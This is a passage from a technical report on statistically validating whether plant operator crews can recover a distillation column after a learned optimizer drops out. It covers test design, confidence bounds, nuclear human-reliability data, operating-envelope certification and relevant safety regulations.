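| E | Familiar | 15, tripped | 16, tripped | 1 |
| F | Low steam | 7, recovered | 12, recovered | 5 |
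| **Average or total** | | **10, 5 of 6 recovered** | **14, 3 of 6 recovered** | **4** |

Unfamiliarity adds an estimated 4 minutes to the diagnosis. The order of the runs matters a lot. Crews that began with the familiar state took an average of 2.3 minutes longer from the low-steam state, and crews that began with low steam took 5.7 minutes longer. If unfamiliarity costs $u$ minutes and having already done one run saves $p$ minutes, then

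$$u - p = 2.3, \qquad u + p = 5.7$$

which gives $u = 4$ and $p = 1.7$. If every crew had started with the familiar state, the tester would have underestimated the effect of unfamiliarity by nearly half.

The pairs also help explain individual failures. Crew E tripped the column from both states, so its problem is probably a lack of skill or training, and keeping the optimizer out of the low-steam state wouldn't solve it. Crews C and D failed only from the low-steam state. With six crews, though, the average is imprecise, and two changed outcomes could easily be luck.

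This calculation assumes that a first run helps crews equally whichever state comes first, which could be wrong if, for example, they learn much more from the harder state. The tester can check this by comparing only the first runs, but that leaves just three crews per state. The design also uses half of the crews' unexpected dropouts on a familiar state. A plant that can't spare those dropouts can announce both runs, but it may then underestimate the effect if surprise and unfamiliarity worsen each other's effects.

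The 4 minutes also include any effect of procedures and displays that suit the familiar state better. For example, a trend display scaled for the old steam flow might show the low-steam state as a flat line at the bottom of the screen. To find out how much this matters, the tester can correct the scale and repeat the pair of runs with other crews.

Operators who joined after the optimizer was installed may have watched the low-steam state for hundreds of hours and never seen the old operating point outside a training session. For a crew of these recent hires, the difference in performance between the two states could be close to zero or even negative. Averaging their results with those of veterans, who used to run the column at the old point, would hide both effects, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

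## How many runs support what claim

If 12 crews all recover the column from the same state, a thirteenth could still fail. The number of runs limits what the results can show, and does so severely when failures are rare.

In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend assuming that performance is unacceptable until a test shows otherwise. A small or careless test then makes approval harder. Under the opposite assumption, a tester could approve an optimizer after four runs because four runs are too few to reveal a problem.

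### The bound for runs without failure

Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below this bound. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true failure probability is at or above the bound, all $n$ runs will be clean, and the tester wrongly reassured, at most one time in 20.

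| Success rate to show | Runs needed without failure | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 84 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 424 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,243 hours |

The times assume 20 to 90 quiet minutes followed by a half-hour recovery. The runs in the last row would take almost six months on one simulator running day and night.

Good crews can easily fail a test that allows no failures. Crews with a true success rate of 99% have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs. The tester can instead plan 93 runs and allow one failure, which also supports a claim of 95% success. The same crews would pass that test about 76% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two plans before the first run.

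### Sixty runs on the column

Nearly every crew would trip the column from a level of 78%, so suppose engineers have lowered the optimizer's level targets. The tester picks five states from the optimizer's new range, and twelve crews each run all five without a failure. If the 60 runs are independent, the average failure probability is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. With one failure in 60, the bound would be about 7.7%.

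This average covers the five tested states, weighted equally. It still holds if some states are harder than others, because uneven failure rates make it less likely to see no failures than even rates with the same average. But it could hide a high failure rate in one state. If a fifth of crews failed from one state and none from the other four, the average would be only 4%.

The average over the runs also doesn't represent the average over the plant's year unless each state's share of the runs matches its share of the hours. Suppose the most common state accounts for half of the hours that the five states represent. It received only 12 of the 60 runs, so the bound on the hour-weighted average is about 11%. If the tester had divided the runs in proportion to hours, giving that state 30, the bound would have stayed at 4.9%.

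Each state has 12 runs, which gives a bound of 22%. Only a crew's first dropout is fully unexpected, so there are also only 12 runs with a surprised crew. Those 12 are spread over five states, with two or three in each.

### Runs by the same crew

Five runs by one crew tell the tester less than five runs by five crews. If the crew has a supervisor who delays every shutdown, that habit will affect all its runs. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where $m$ is the number of runs per crew and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same crew:

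$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 60 / 1.8, or 33, independent runs, and the bound rises from 4.9% to about 8.6%. This approximation is probably cautious. A model in which crews' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation gives a bound of about 6.9%.

Repeating runs with the same crews soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs by the same crew, 12 crews can never provide more than the equivalent of 12 / 0.2 = 60 independent runs, however many runs each crew does. Adding crews would help much more than adding runs per crew.

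The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that can't be tested with a clean record, because there are no failures from which to estimate it. In the invented results for crews A to F, the correlation between passing from the familiar state and passing from the low-steam state was 0.45. Using 0.45 instead of 0.2 would raise the bound for 60 clean runs to about 13%. The crews' recovery times are more informative than their pass records, since they vary even when every crew passes.

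The correction matters less if the 12 crews are the plant's entire roster and the claim covers only them. The average that the test measured then includes any lasting differences between crews, and the 4.9% bound applies. The bound stops applying once people retire or swap shifts, so a claim about next year's operators needs the correction.

### Ways to spoil a clean record

A tester needs to report runs from sampled states separately from runs found by a search for the worst case. With 40 clean runs from sampled states and 20 from the search, the sampled runs alone support a bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. Pooling all 60 would lower the bound to 4.9%, but the search runs don't justify that, even though their states are supposed to be harder. The search found states that are hard for a simulated operator, and people might find some of them easy, such as a rainstorm they recognise at once.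 The search also gives no probability of choosing each state, so the tester can't weight the results as in importance sampling.

The bound also assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. If a tester stops at the first failure, blames a faulty scenario and reports only the runs before it, the report will never show a failure. A milder version is to plan 59 runs and, after one failure, extend the test to 93 and apply the rule that allows one failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, this raises the chance of a false pass from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Testers can legitimately stop early or extend a test if they set the rule beforehand and adjust the bound for it.

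Retraining after a failure has a similar effect. If the plant retrains its crews and they improve, the earlier runs no longer reflect how they perform. If it retrains the optimizer, the old states may never occur again. In either case the tester has to start a new set of runs, and should still report the old one. Otherwise a plant could keep retraining until it passed by chance. If the true failure rate is 5% and retraining achieves nothing, a plant that makes three attempts at 59 clean runs has a 14% chance of passing at least once.

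Testing more states makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. A state from which 22% of crews fail has a 5% chance of producing 12 clean runs. If the tester approves every state with a clean record, and results from different states are independent, the chance of approving at least one of five such states is about 23%. With 20 such states it would be 64%. The tester could demand 99% confidence for each of the five states, but 12 clean runs would then show only that each state's failure rate is below 32%.

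The correction isn't necessary if the plant approves the optimizer only when all five states pass. A state that operators can't reliably recover from would then have to pass its own 12 runs by chance, and lucky results in the other states wouldn't make that more likely.

### Using the time margin

A crew that recovers with one minute to spare counts the same in these bounds as a crew that recovers with 20. The tester can learn more by analyzing how much time each crew had left.

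Suppose 12 crews recover from a level of 42%, which gives them 32 minutes. They take a median of 16 minutes, with the same spread as in the earlier examples. The pass-or-fail results give an upper bound of 22% on the probability of failure. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a standard tolerance-limit calculation lowers that bound to about 9%.

The crews would need about 36 minutes to get the bound down to 5%, which means a starting level of about 35%. A tester who knew the true median and spread could approve a starting level of 51%. The 16-point difference comes from having to estimate both from only 12 crews.

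Nuclear analysts use the same kind of model. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, describe a method from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) that calculates the probability of running out of time as

$$P_{\text{late}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(T_{\text{available}}/T_{\text{required}})}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $T_{\text{required}}$ is a typical crew's time and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithm of the times. The KAERI team uses 0.3403 for $\sigma$. The column example uses about 0.3, and switching to the KAERI value would lower the highest level that meets 95% recoverability from 51% to 48%.

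Other data suggest much wider spreads. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) summarises analyses of operators' response times for the NRC. Lognormal distributions generally fitted best. For long tasks, twice the median time seemed a reasonable upper figure for the slowest 5% of crews, but the ratio reached six in one set of experiments. The uncertainty was largest for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes, like those in the column.

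A starting level of 42% would just meet the 95% requirement if the ratio were two, but with a ratio of six, crews would need 96 minutes, which no starting level in the column gives them. A tester who uses a spread from elsewhere could therefore reach almost any verdict, so the verdict has to be based mainly on the plant's own times.

The main assumption is that failures are the slow end of the same distribution as successes. A crew that settles on the wrong explanation may never recover the plant, and how often this happens can't be estimated from the times of crews that understood the problem. Chang describes a training scenario in which one of 14 crews failed to determine that a cooling-water pump had tripped, even though the alarm panel had been dark just before. One failure in 14 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 30%. If the true rate is 1 in 14, there is a 41% chance that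 none of 12 crews will fail this way, and the time model would then omit such failures.

The KAERI method adds a separate probability of cognitive error. Kim and colleagues note that benchmarking around 2010 found that methods based only on response times may be unsuitable for judging diagnostic difficulty. A recovery test should likewise report slow crews and mistaken crews separately. In the time model, crews that tripped the column should count only as having needed longer than the time available.

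### Borrowing strength across crews and states

A hierarchical model analyses all 60 runs together and lets each crew and each state have its own effect on the time required:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The model expresses the result of crew $i$'s run from state $j$ as $\mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the average, $a_i$ is the crew's effect, $b_j$ is the state's effect, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. It treats the crew effects as draws from one distribution and the state effects as draws from another, so each state's estimate uses the other states' runs as well as its own. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) similarly separates crew-to-crew differences from other influences on nuclear operators' times.

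To see what this does, take the time for diagnosis in minutes. The average over all the states is 10, and the 12 runs from one unfamiliar state average 14. If states typically differ by 2 minutes (one standard deviation) and runs from the same state by 5, the weight on the state's own runs is

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 5^2/12} \approx 0.66$$

The estimate for the state is therefore about 12.6 minutes. Pulling extreme averages toward the middle is sensible when they are mostly luck, but it assumes that nobody had a reason to expect this state to be harder. The tester may have chosen it because it was unfamiliar. On the column, the 1.4 minutes that the model removes correspond to about 2 points of level. Adding each state's distance from manual operation to the model would reduce the problem, although five states are too few to estimate its effect well.

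The model can distinguish a crew's skill from a state's difficulty only if different crews run some of the same states. When there isn't time for every crew to run every state, O'Hara and Wachtel advise giving each crew a representative range of scenarios and balancing the order of the scenarios.

A hierarchical model of pass-or-fail results is much less useful when every run succeeds. Sixty successes in sixty runs contain almost no information about how much crews or states differ, so the answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about those differences.

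### Evidence from nuclear databases

The tester could also start from what other operators have done. Two large databases hold results from simulator training at nuclear plants.

The NRC built SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), in which plant staff record whether crews performed each expected step. According to the NRC, the South Texas Project has used it since 2012. Participation is voluntary, and in its *Final Supporting Statement for Collection of Operator Simulator Training Data*, the NRC expected 15 of about 76 stations to participate. By March 2018, SACADA held 26,153 results, each for one crew on one step. Of these, 209 (0.8%) were unsatisfactory. The NRC has released data up to March 2019 as counts of failures and trials.

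HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) is KAERI's counterpart, in which specialists review recordings and logs of the training. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the HuREX table for the APR1400, a Korean reactor with a digital control room, has 45,000 rows. But *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) traces KAERI's 2017–2019 digital control-room data to 165 training runs. Each run therefore supplied about 270 rows, so the rows are heavily clustered by run. Crews ran each of the 20 scenarios only 5 to 12 times, so HuREX has no more runs of any one emergency than the column test has from one state.

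A Bayesian estimate combines such data with the plant's own. One formula that Kim and colleagues give for SACADA is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_0 n_0 + f}{n_0 + n}$$

where $p_0$ is the earlier estimate of the failure probability, $n_0$ is the number of runs that the analyst treats it as being worth, and $f$ is the number of failures in $n$ new runs. If the analyst starts from 1% and treats it as worth 100 runs, 60 clean runs lower the estimate to about 0.6%, with an upper 95% limit of 1.9%. With a uniform prior, which favours no failure rate over another, the limit is 4.8%, almost the same as the ordinary bound. The difference comes entirely from the 100 runs that nobody did on the column.

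Choosing a tiny $n_0$ so that the data determine the estimate doesn't work either when no run has failed. At $n_0 = 0.001$, the formula gives a failure probability of practically zero after 60 successes.

Using data from these databases also requires assumptions that an optimizer-chosen state is likely to violate. SACADA analysts assume that different tasks in similar contexts have similar reliability, but SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations for each type of thinking, so close matches are scarce. HuREX analysts assume the same procedures and screens as in the original training, and normally give no credit for an action that no procedure describes. In the KAERI method, the basic probability of a diagnostic error is about 0.2% for trained nuclear crews following procedures. That is probably far too low for operators facing a column state that no procedure covers.

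Even within nuclear power, combining the data is difficult. Chang reports that preliminary comparisons found non-negligible differences between simulator data and other sources. *A feasibility study on the integration of human performance data* (2026) describes methods for combining results from different simulators as still incomplete. Nishiono, in *Identifying HRA Data Requirements for Digital Control Rooms*, finds no generally accepted criterion for how much data is enough.

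Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried to quantify uncertainty in human error probabilities using synthetic data. In their three example cases, the upper end of the range for an error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the lower end. The ratio could reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three data entries, and a chemical plant state chosen by an optimizer has none.

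The databases are therefore more useful for planning a test than for judging its result. The tester can use them to choose a range of spreads in crew times when calculating how many crews the test needs, and can check that range against the plant's own times. If the analyst uses a prior failure rate, the report should also give the result without it.

### What one plant's crews can show

A plant with 12 crews can support some useful claims.

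| Claim | Evidence needed | Feasible with 12 crews? |
|---|---|---|
| Crews don't always recover from this state | One failure | Yes |
| Fewer than a quarter of crews fail from this state | 11 crews without failure | Yes |
| The average failure rate over five states is below 10%, with prepared crews | 60 runs without failure, if the correlation is 0.2 | Yes |
| At least 95% of surprised crews recover | 59 crews without failure | Not in one year |
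| At least 99% of crews recover from this state | 299 crews without failure | No |

If crews could be fully surprised again after a year, 12 crews would take five years to complete 59 runs in which the crew was surprised. By then the plant would probably have retrained the optimizer, and the runs would still not be independent. The time model could support a 95% claim for prepared crews sooner, but only if the states have generous margins and mistaken diagnoses are rare.

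Plants that use the same optimizer on similar units could pool their crews. About 25 plants with 12 crews each would supply the 299 needed for a 99% claim, if the plants' operators, screens and procedures were similar enough to count as one population.

A plant with five crews can conclude much less. If all five recover from a state, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, so pass-or-fail results can't show that even three-quarters of similar crews would recover. The tests can still find serious problems and measure how much time the crews have to spare.

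## Whether test results can certify an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of states in which engineers allow the optimizer to hold the plant. Crews can test only one state at a time, and even the envelope for a single distillation column contains far more states than they could try. Anyone who approves an envelope is therefore claiming that crews can recover the plant from states that nobody has tested.

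### When a tested state can stand for others

The liquid level in the hypothetical column is an easy case. After a dropout, the level rises by 1.5 percentage points a minute until the column trips at 90%. A lower starting level gives the crew more time and changes little else, so if crews recover reliably from 51%, they should also recover from 45%. The tester can put most of the runs at the top of the proposed range, where recovery is hardest.

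The range also needs a lower limit, because a crew that overcorrects from a low level could drain the column. Engineers might therefore set that limit at 30%.

Another reason to concentrate on the top of the range is that, if a high level saves steam, the optimizer will tend to keep the level as high as it is allowed to. Averaging recoverability over the whole range would then overstate it, because the plant would be in the permitted states that are hardest to recover from most of the time.

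This kind of reasoning can go wrong when two variables interact. Suppose crews pass a test that starts with the level at 51% and rising at the usual rate, and another that starts at 25% in a storm that raises the level by 2.5 points a minute. Engineers might then approve any starting level from 25% to 51% with any rate of rise up to 2.5 points a minute, which would include starting at 51% in the storm, a combination neither test covered.

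| Starting level | Rise, points per minute | Time available | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (tested) | 1.5 | 26 minutes | 95% |
| 25% (tested) | 2.5 | 26 minutes | 95% |
| 38% (halfway between) | 2.0 | 26 minutes | 95% |
| 51% (both at their maximum) | 2.5 | 15.6 minutes | 47% |

The state halfway between the tests is fine, but more than half of the crews would fail from the corner of the approved region. The engineers should have limited the combination of level $L$ and rate $r$:

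$$\frac{90 - L}{r} \ge 26 \text{ minutes}$$

A change of flow regime, such as the dumping of an argon column, causes a more abrupt failure. Suppose the trays in the hypothetical column hold enough liquid to raise the level by 20 points. If the vapour flow falls too far after a dropout, the trays empty and the level soon rises from 60% to 80%, leaving the crew less than 7 minutes. From a state with slightly more steam, the trays never empty and the crew has 20 minutes. Runs from that state would not reveal the danger, so engineers have to find such thresholds from the physics and keep the envelope on one side of them.

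Whether an alarm alerts the crew can also depend on the starting state. Suppose engineers add a high-level alarm at 55%. If the column starts from 54%, the alarm sounds 40 seconds after the dropout and about 98% of crews recover. If it starts from 56%, the alarm has been active for hours and someone has already acknowledged it. The crew has to notice the rise without a new alarm, and recoverability falls to about 88%. Tests at only 50% and 54% would have shown recoverability of 97% and 98%, suggesting that the starting level hardly matters.

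Interpolation is therefore reasonable where the physics, alarms and procedures stay the same and crews have tried the hardest combination of variables. Engineers can run a simulated operator at many points between the tested states to look for sudden changes, but the simulation won't show any that its designers didn't build in.

### Fitting a boundary and shrinking it

A statistical model can estimate where recoverability falls below the required value. Suppose 12 prepared crews each try the column from five levels. All 12 recover from 42%, 11 from 51%, 9 from 60%, 6 from 66% and none from 78%. Logistic regression, a standard method for pass-or-fail results, gives

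$$\ln\frac{R(L)}{1-R(L)} = 15.1 - 0.233\,L$$

where $R(L)$ is the recoverability from level $L$. The curve crosses 95% at a level of about 52%.

That is only the best estimate. A cautious tester approves a state $s$ only if the lower confidence limit on its recoverability, $R_{\text{low}}(s)$, meets the requirement:

$$E = \{\,s : R_{\text{low}}(s) \ge 0.95\,\}$$

At 95% confidence, this lowers the boundary from 52% to about 42%. Even 42% is slightly too high, because the calculation treats the 60 runs as independent although each crew did five of them.

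If every crew had recovered from every level, the model could not have located a boundary. A tester who wants to find the envelope's boundary therefore has to include states from which crews will probably fail, and can't also expect every crew to recover.

The confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the crews' results, but not for errors in the simulator or in the assumed shape of the curve. More flexible models, such as Gaussian processes, give wider uncertainty ranges far from the tested states, but they usually still assume a smooth response and would miss a dump. Engineers have to add a margin for both kinds of error, and it can be large. At 42% the crew has 32 minutes. If the true rate of rise could be 1.8 points a minute instead of 1.5, the column has to start at 32% to give the crew the same time. If the level also wanders by up to 5 points around its target, the highest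 safe target is 27%, which is below the 30% minimum and leaves no operating envelope.

In that situation, changing what happens at a dropout will probably help more than further testing. If a fallback loop halved the rate of rise to 0.75 points a minute, the target could be about 56%, with the same allowances for error and wandering. This assumes an alarm announces the dropout, because otherwise the crew would take longer to notice the slower rise. Crews would also have to repeat the test with the new fallback.

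### How the nuclear industry validates a control room

Nuclear regulators have long had a similar problem, because no simulator programme can cover every possible accident. Their closest equivalent to certifying an envelope is integrated system validation, which is part of the reviews described in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). In this validation, evaluators use performance-based tests to determine whether hardware, software and personnel together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish firm Tecnatom cites this definition in a white paper for a 2015 workshop of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, published in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017).

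O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, set out what evaluators need in order to predict real operation from such tests. They describe four forms of validity:

- **System representation.** The simulator, screens, operators and scenarios have to represent the real ones. Screens need high fidelity, while evaluators have to sample things that vary, such as operators' experience. Some scenarios should have a detailed procedure and others should not.
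- **Performance representation.** The measures have to capture what matters for safety. Highly trained operators can often compensate for a poor design, so a good plant outcome may conceal a workload that they couldn't sustain.
- **Test design.** The way evaluators run the tests must not produce the result. If experienced crews get all the difficult scenarios and new crews get the easy ones, success in both doesn't show that new crews could handle the difficult ones.
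- **Statistical conclusion.** Performance has to be far enough inside the limits to allow for variation that the tests didn't include.

Evaluators can base acceptance criteria on an engineering requirement, the performance of an accepted older system, norms from many earlier evaluations, or expert judgement. For the column, the trip limit is an engineering requirement. A comparison with the old operating point would also be useful, but requiring crews to recover from the optimizer's states at least as often as from that point would set too low a standard, since only 77% of crews recover from a dropout at 60%. Running the column there was acceptable before the optimizer only because operators were already moving the valves themselves. Norms from earlier evaluations don't yet seem to exist for learned optimizers.

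O'Hara and colleagues explain that there may be too few runs under constant conditions for reliable estimates. Crews may also succeed with different strategies, so averaging their results can be meaningless. Where statistical tests aren't justified, evaluators compare the observed variation with the criterion and explain why the margin is sufficient.

O'Hara and colleagues argue that "a design can never truly be validated", because it can only withstand a serious attempt to show that it is unacceptable. Integrated system validation therefore bases acceptance of a design on sampled scenarios and an argument that they are representative. It doesn't certify a failure rate, and it is only one part of a wider safety evaluation.

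The method has critics within the industry. In *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, Boring and Lau (2015) point out that evaluators rarely select crews or scenarios at random, and that simulator studies typically need more than 10 data points per condition to detect a medium-sized effect. Simulators may also reproduce rare events inaccurately. Their most important objection for an operating envelope is that no formal method can determine what share of all possible scenarios a test has covered. The same problem applies to the states between the tested ones.

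Alonso's objections are more practical. Evaluators don't have time to examine everything in detail, and a serious problem found at the end of a project can be very hard to fix. He also warns against validating only changes to safety systems, because changes to other systems can alter operators' tasks. A learned optimizer is one such system, since engineers would normally class it as part of ordinary control.

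Outsiders also can't easily judge how well validation predicts later performance. The review *Approaches to performance based evaluations of control rooms in the nuclear domain* had to rely on public documents because companies keep their validation plans and results confidential.

Boring and Lau suggest collecting evidence throughout the design and combining it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach seems better for a learned optimizer than one decisive test, because a safety case can include the physics, the simulator checks and the interlocks as well as the crews' results.

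### Making takeover risk the criterion

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) consider nuclear plants in which AI controls hazardous processes but people can still step in. They argue that the essential criterion for such automation is acceptable risk when control passes between AI and people, in either direction. These transfers can be dangerous even with ordinary automation. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, a transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual was not properly completed, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

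A recovery test is more useful if it covers handovers in either direction between the optimizer and the crew. After the accident at Nanjing, the operators stabilized the plant and gave it back to the algorithm. An optimizer that restarts from a state the crew has created could upset the plant again, so some runs should continue until the optimizer is back in control.

Mascherona and colleagues base acceptability on a British legal principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Companies have to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For takeovers, they propose four steps:

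1. Find and address the possible causes of a failed takeover, using a hazard analysis.
2. Apply established good practice, including industry standards.
3. Add safety margins and further layers of defence against causes that nobody has identified.
4. If necessary, estimate the risk numerically and compare it with the regulator's targets.

Recovery drills would mainly contribute to steps 1 and 4. A drill may reveal a cause that the hazard analysis missed, and the share of crews that fail is an input to the numerical estimate. Mascherona and colleagues analyzed the hazards of generic takeovers and identified, for example, an operator who takes control without understanding the plant's current state and an AI that asks for help too late. They didn't run drills or estimate a failure rate, and they suggest applying the method to an automated reactor start-up next.

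*SecODD* (2026), a proposal from cyber defence, comes closer to a measurement. It describes the conditions under which a defensive AI agent may operate, including the probability that a qualified person overrides it before a set time limit. This probability can vary over time and with how much authority the agent has. The estimate comes from records such as acknowledgement logs and the availability of the override channel. A plant could keep similar records of how quickly operators respond to the optimizer's alarms. But an override only starts the recovery, and an operator can switch off the optimizer within seconds and still trip the column 20 minutes later.

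Control engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe by proving that it stays within a set of safe states. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that learned components are difficult to verify formally, and calls for new approaches to certification and for safety methods that use operators' ability to override the system.

The best argument for certifying an envelope is that engineers will set limits for the optimizer anyway. If they consider only what the equipment can tolerate, they might set the column's limit at 85%, which would leave a crew little more than 3 minutes to recover. Limits that also take account of drill results are better, even if the drills are imperfect.

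The case against certifying an operating envelope from test results is that the evidence is weak. Few plants have enough crews to show even 95% recoverability, and crews in a simulator half expect a failure. An optimizer trained in the simulator may also have learned the simulator's errors.

Test results also become outdated through drift, even if the test was perfect. O'Hara and colleagues list later changes in the operator population as a threat to validity. Suppose the column's operators lose practice while the optimizer runs well, and the time a typical crew requires grows from 16 minutes to 18. At 51%, recoverability falls from 95% to 89%, although the column and the optimizer haven't changed.

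These objections rule out a permanent certificate that guarantees a failure rate throughout the envelope. Temporary permission to operate in a smaller region is easier to defend, especially if the plant has other protection.

### Disproof, support and sole proof

Drills provide their strongest evidence when crews fail. If 3 of 12 crews fail from a state, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is above 7%, which is enough to reject the claim that the state meets a requirement of 95% recoverability. The same 12 crews could not have demonstrated 95% recoverability even if all had succeeded. An engineer can still dispute the rejection, but has to produce evidence that the simulator was too pessimistic.

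Drills can also support a safety case for a plant that has independent interlocks. Suppose the optimizer drops out twice a year, crews fail to recover the plant in 5% of drills, and the interlock fails 1% of the time it is needed. If crews fail at the same rate in operation, the interlock would have to act about once in 10 years, and both protections would fail about once in 1,000 years. If crews instead fail 20% of the time in operation, the interlock would have to act about once in 2.5 years, and both would fail about once in 250 years. The interlock would still prevent most accidents. The calculation doesn't apply if one fault can defeat both protections, for example when the crew and the interlock rely on the same stuck sensor.

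Drills alone can't realistically prove safety against a serious hazard. With two dropouts a year and no interlock, a target of one accident in 10,000 years would allow crews to fail once in 20,000 dropouts. Demonstrating that failure rate would take about 60,000 drills without a failure.

### What current rules would accept

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. Engineers who apply it often list the independent protections against an accident and give each one credit for reducing the risk. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a functional safety consultancy, the standard limits the credit for the ordinary control system to a factor of 10, limits how many times that system can count in one accident scenario, and requires protections to be independent of each other. An operator who relies on the control system's alarms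 and screens is not independent of that system.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives similar figures for people. In a well-designed system, engineers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action once in 10 demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a rate of once in 100 may be achievable. The guidance dates from when parts of a related standard were still drafts, but its figures are consistent with the limit of 10.

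Anyone who claims a failure probability better than 1 in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm has to treat the alarm system and the operator together as a safety-related system. HSE cites industry guidance that the alarm should be independent of process control and have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". Recovery from an unfamiliar state rarely meets that description, because the right valve move depends on the state. A rule to shut down the column whenever a particular alarm sounds would fit it much better.

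The equipment limits the credit as well. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates a failure probability of 0.045 for ordinary control-system hardware and 0.024 for safety-rated hardware in its examples. If 95% of crews recover and the ordinary hardware fails independently, the combined failure probability is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.955 \approx 0.093$$

That is only just better than 1 in 10. Even perfect crews couldn't achieve 1 in 100 with either kind of hardware. If the optimizer runs in the same controller as the alarm, one failure could stop both, and the operators' response might earn no credit. Under IEC 61511, drills could therefore support a modest credit for the crew but couldn't replace an interlock.

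The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight may not apply to a process optimizer. The act classes certain AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, including those used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure, so software that only saves energy in a chemical plant may fall outside this category. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can monitor them, override them and halt them in a safe state. The act sets no minimum success rate for takeovers. Drills would be good evidence that oversight works in practice, particularly since stopping the software doesn't make the plant safe.

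These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so plant managers should confirm which date is in force.

The NRC published the newest US nuclear rule, a licensing framework called 10 CFR Part 53, on March 30, 2026, and it took effect on April 29 (American Action Forum, 2026). *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes it as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes. It doesn't cover chemical plants, but it shows how a strict regulator now treats highly automated nuclear plants.

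The eCFR section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to describe the roles of people and automation and explain how they assign safety functions to each. Licensed operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from where they work. The staffing plan must explain how engineers will help operators in situations that procedures and training don't cover. A process plant could usefully copy that requirement for states chosen by an optimizer. The section sets no numerical limit on how often operators may fail.

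The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains that NUREG-0711 was written for large light-water reactors and may not suit new designs, some of which may need hardly any human intervention. It advises reviewers to concentrate on the human actions that matter most for safety and are likely to be difficult. Recovery drills could then support an applicant's claim that operators can perform a particular action, but the drills matter much less if the plant stays safe without it.

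None of these rules appears to let a plant certify an operating envelope from recovery drills alone. A plant that wants such a certificate would have to issue it internally, as part of its safety case.

### What the certificate has to name

An internal certificate should describe the envelope as combinations of variables, and list the states that crews tried and the results. It should also name:

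- the optimizer's version, including its objective and the limits on its moves
- the fallback arrangement and the kinds of takeover that crews practised, since a test of dropouts says little about wrong steering
- the simulator's version and the range over which engineers have checked it
- the number of crews, their staffing and how recently they had run the plant by hand
- the displays, alarms and procedures they used
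- an expiry date

A year is a sensible starting point for the validity period, because plants commonly update simulators and retrain operators about that often. Staff turnover may justify a shorter period. If 15% of the operators leave each year, about 28% of the original group will have left after two years.

Software outside the optimizer should check continuously whether the plant is inside the envelope. If a storm pushes the column toward the boundary, it should alert the crew while there is still time for an orderly takeover. If the alert came only after the column had left the envelope, the crew would have to take over in a state that nobody has approved.

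Some changes should trigger a retest before the certificate expires. O'Hara and colleagues recommend limited, focused tests after minor corrections, and repeating the validation if a problem is more serious or its cause is unclear. A plant could apply the same principle:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the optimizer or change its objective | Run it for simulated months and have crews test any new kinds of state |
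| Engineers change the fallback, alarms, displays or procedures | Repeat the hardest states |
| Engineers replace equipment or discover a simulator error | Recalculate the time available and repeat any state that has lost its margin |
| The plant reduces staffing or hires many new operators | Test the new crews |
| A real takeover goes worse than the drills predicted | Suspend that part of the envelope until engineers can explain the difference |

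If a certificate lapses, the plant can keep using the optimizer by restricting it to familiar states, or by having it recommend settings that operators enter themselves, as ENEOS Materials did at Yokkaichi for the first six months. Entering the settings would also give the operators some of the practice they had lost.
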